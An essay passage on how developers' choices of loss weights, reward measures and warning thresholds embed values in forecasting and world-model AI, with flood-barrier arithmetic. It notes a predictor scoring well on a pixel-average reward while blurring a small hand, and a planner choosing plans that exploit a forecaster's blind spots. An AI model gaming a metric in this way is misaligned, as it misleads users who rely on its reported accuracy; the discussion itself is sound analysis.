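Real networks have limited capacity. Suppose a network's loss on a variable, before weighting, is 1/s, where s is the share of its capacity devoted to that variable. With equal weights for temperature and rain, the network would split its capacity evenly and have a loss of 2 on each. With weights of 1 for temperature and 0.1 for rain, it would minimise the total weighted loss by devoting 76% of its capacity to temperature, and the loss on rain would rise to 4.2. The developers' priorities thus determine where the predictor is weak, though they matter less as predictors improve.

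Weighting by area also implies a priority, because it gives a square kilometre of empty ocean the same importance as a square kilometre of Lagos. That makes sense to a physicist but not to an emergency planner.

Accuracy also varies between countries, although none of these losses has a term for country. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) cites a finding that a seven-day temperature forecast in a rich country is more accurate than a one-day forecast in a poor one. It adds that a recent AI model, AIFS, improved forecasts most in wealthier and more densely populated regions. In contrast, *SAFE* (2025) compared the errors of several AI models and found that, from 48 hours ahead, every model did worse in countries with higher incomes, and the gap grew with lead time.

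These findings may not conflict. *SAFE* compares raw errors, and weather is harder to forecast in much of the rich world than in the tropics because it changes more from day to day. In any case, a lower error in one country is not evidence that anyone wanted forecasts to be more accurate there.

### The measure that later training rewards

A predictor can also go through something like post-training. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained video world models on recordings of a robot arm in the usual way, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that measured how closely the predicted video matched the real one. Before reinforcement learning, the model often repeated frames when it predicted several steps ahead. About a fifth of the tokens do not change from one frame to the next, so copying was probably an easy way to lower the training loss. A few hundred steps of reinforcement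 learning cut the rate of repetition from 48.6% to 9.9%.

The researchers then trained five versions, each with a different measure as its reward. Some measures compare pixels one by one, and others estimate how similar two pictures look. Each version generally did best on the measure it was trained on. The researchers had therefore chosen a slightly different meaning of "accurate" for each version.

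The choice of measure could affect someone's safety. If the measure is an average over pixels, a hand that fills 1% of the picture gets 1% of the weight, so a predictor can blur the hand and still score well. Tran makes a similar point about JEPAs. They are designed to discard irrelevant information, but the training objective determines what counts as irrelevant. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that standard measures do not fully capture the qualities users want.

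Because the recordings show past events, this reward at least does not favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

### Acting on a 15% chance

Even a perfect probability does not determine what to do. Suppose a town can put up flood barriers at a cost of C, and they would prevent a loss of L if the river flooded. Barriers are worth the cost when the probability of a flood, p, satisfies

p × L > C, or p > C / L.

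If the barriers cost 10 and the loss is 100, the town should act whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. If it counts the loss as 40, perhaps by including damage to buildings but not tenants' belongings or lost wages, it should act only above 25%. With a forecast of 15%, the expected loss is 15 under the first count, which justifies the barriers, and 6 under the second, which doesn't.

The threshold plays the same role as w in the reservoir's objective, and it exists even if there is no planner and a person reads the forecast. A predictor that only answers questions leaves this value for its user to set.

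Developers can also build the threshold into the predictor by training it to output "warn" or "don't warn" instead of a probability. If a missed flood counts nine times as much as a false alarm in the training loss, the best policy is to warn whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. If it counts three times as much, the threshold is 25%. Two networks trained with these different losses could encode the same information about the river, yet on the same night one could output "warn" and the other "don't warn".

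Similarly, if the loss penalises each centimetre of underestimation of a river's level nine times as heavily as each centimetre of overestimation, the network learns to forecast a level that the river has only a 10% chance of exceeding. Unlike the low weight on rain, this tendency to forecast high levels would remain however much data and capacity the network had.

### Whose values these are

Training on unlimited accurate data would remove some of these orderings and leave others. It would correct the halved house count, which has the same effect as valuing houses less but doesn't reflect anyone's preference. It would also remove the effect of GraphCast's loss weights, which reflect its developers' priorities only while the network has to make trade-offs. Evo 2's gap would remain as long as its developers kept the viruses out of the training data.

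The lopsided loss is the strongest candidate for a value in the predictor. The network's parameters store a ranking of which mistake is worse, and that ranking affects every warning. Its makers chose the ranking, so it is their value too, but after training it no longer depends on them. The definition used here counts an ordering as a value wherever the system stores it, so the claim that all values come from the objective and scaffolding is false. The claim is closer to true for a predictor that outputs probabilities and was trained with a loss that rewards accurate ones. Leaving aside aims that might arise inside it by accident, such a network can have blind spots and imitate the people in its data, but it has no preference about whether the village floods.

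A flooded villager suffers the same harm whether the cause was w, a lopsided loss or a bad forecast, but whoever has to prevent the next flood needs to know which it was. Engineers can find a forecasting error by comparing forecasts with gauge readings, and more data will help. But no measurement can show that a missed flood should have counted twenty times as much as a false alarm instead of nine, so engineers have to ask the people who live with the result.

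The distinction also bears on Byrnes's worry about ruthless AI. A low weight on rain would not make a network resist correction or look for ways to flood anyone. A planner connected to that network could do more damage, because it would tend to select plans that cause floods the network fails to predict. An audit of the planner's objective would not find this weakness.

According to Chatellier, LeCun told a French newspaper in March 2026 that society and its democratic institutions should decide how best to use AI. But they can decide only what they know about and can change. A town can revise its threshold in an afternoon, but few towns could retrain a weather model to give more weight to rain.
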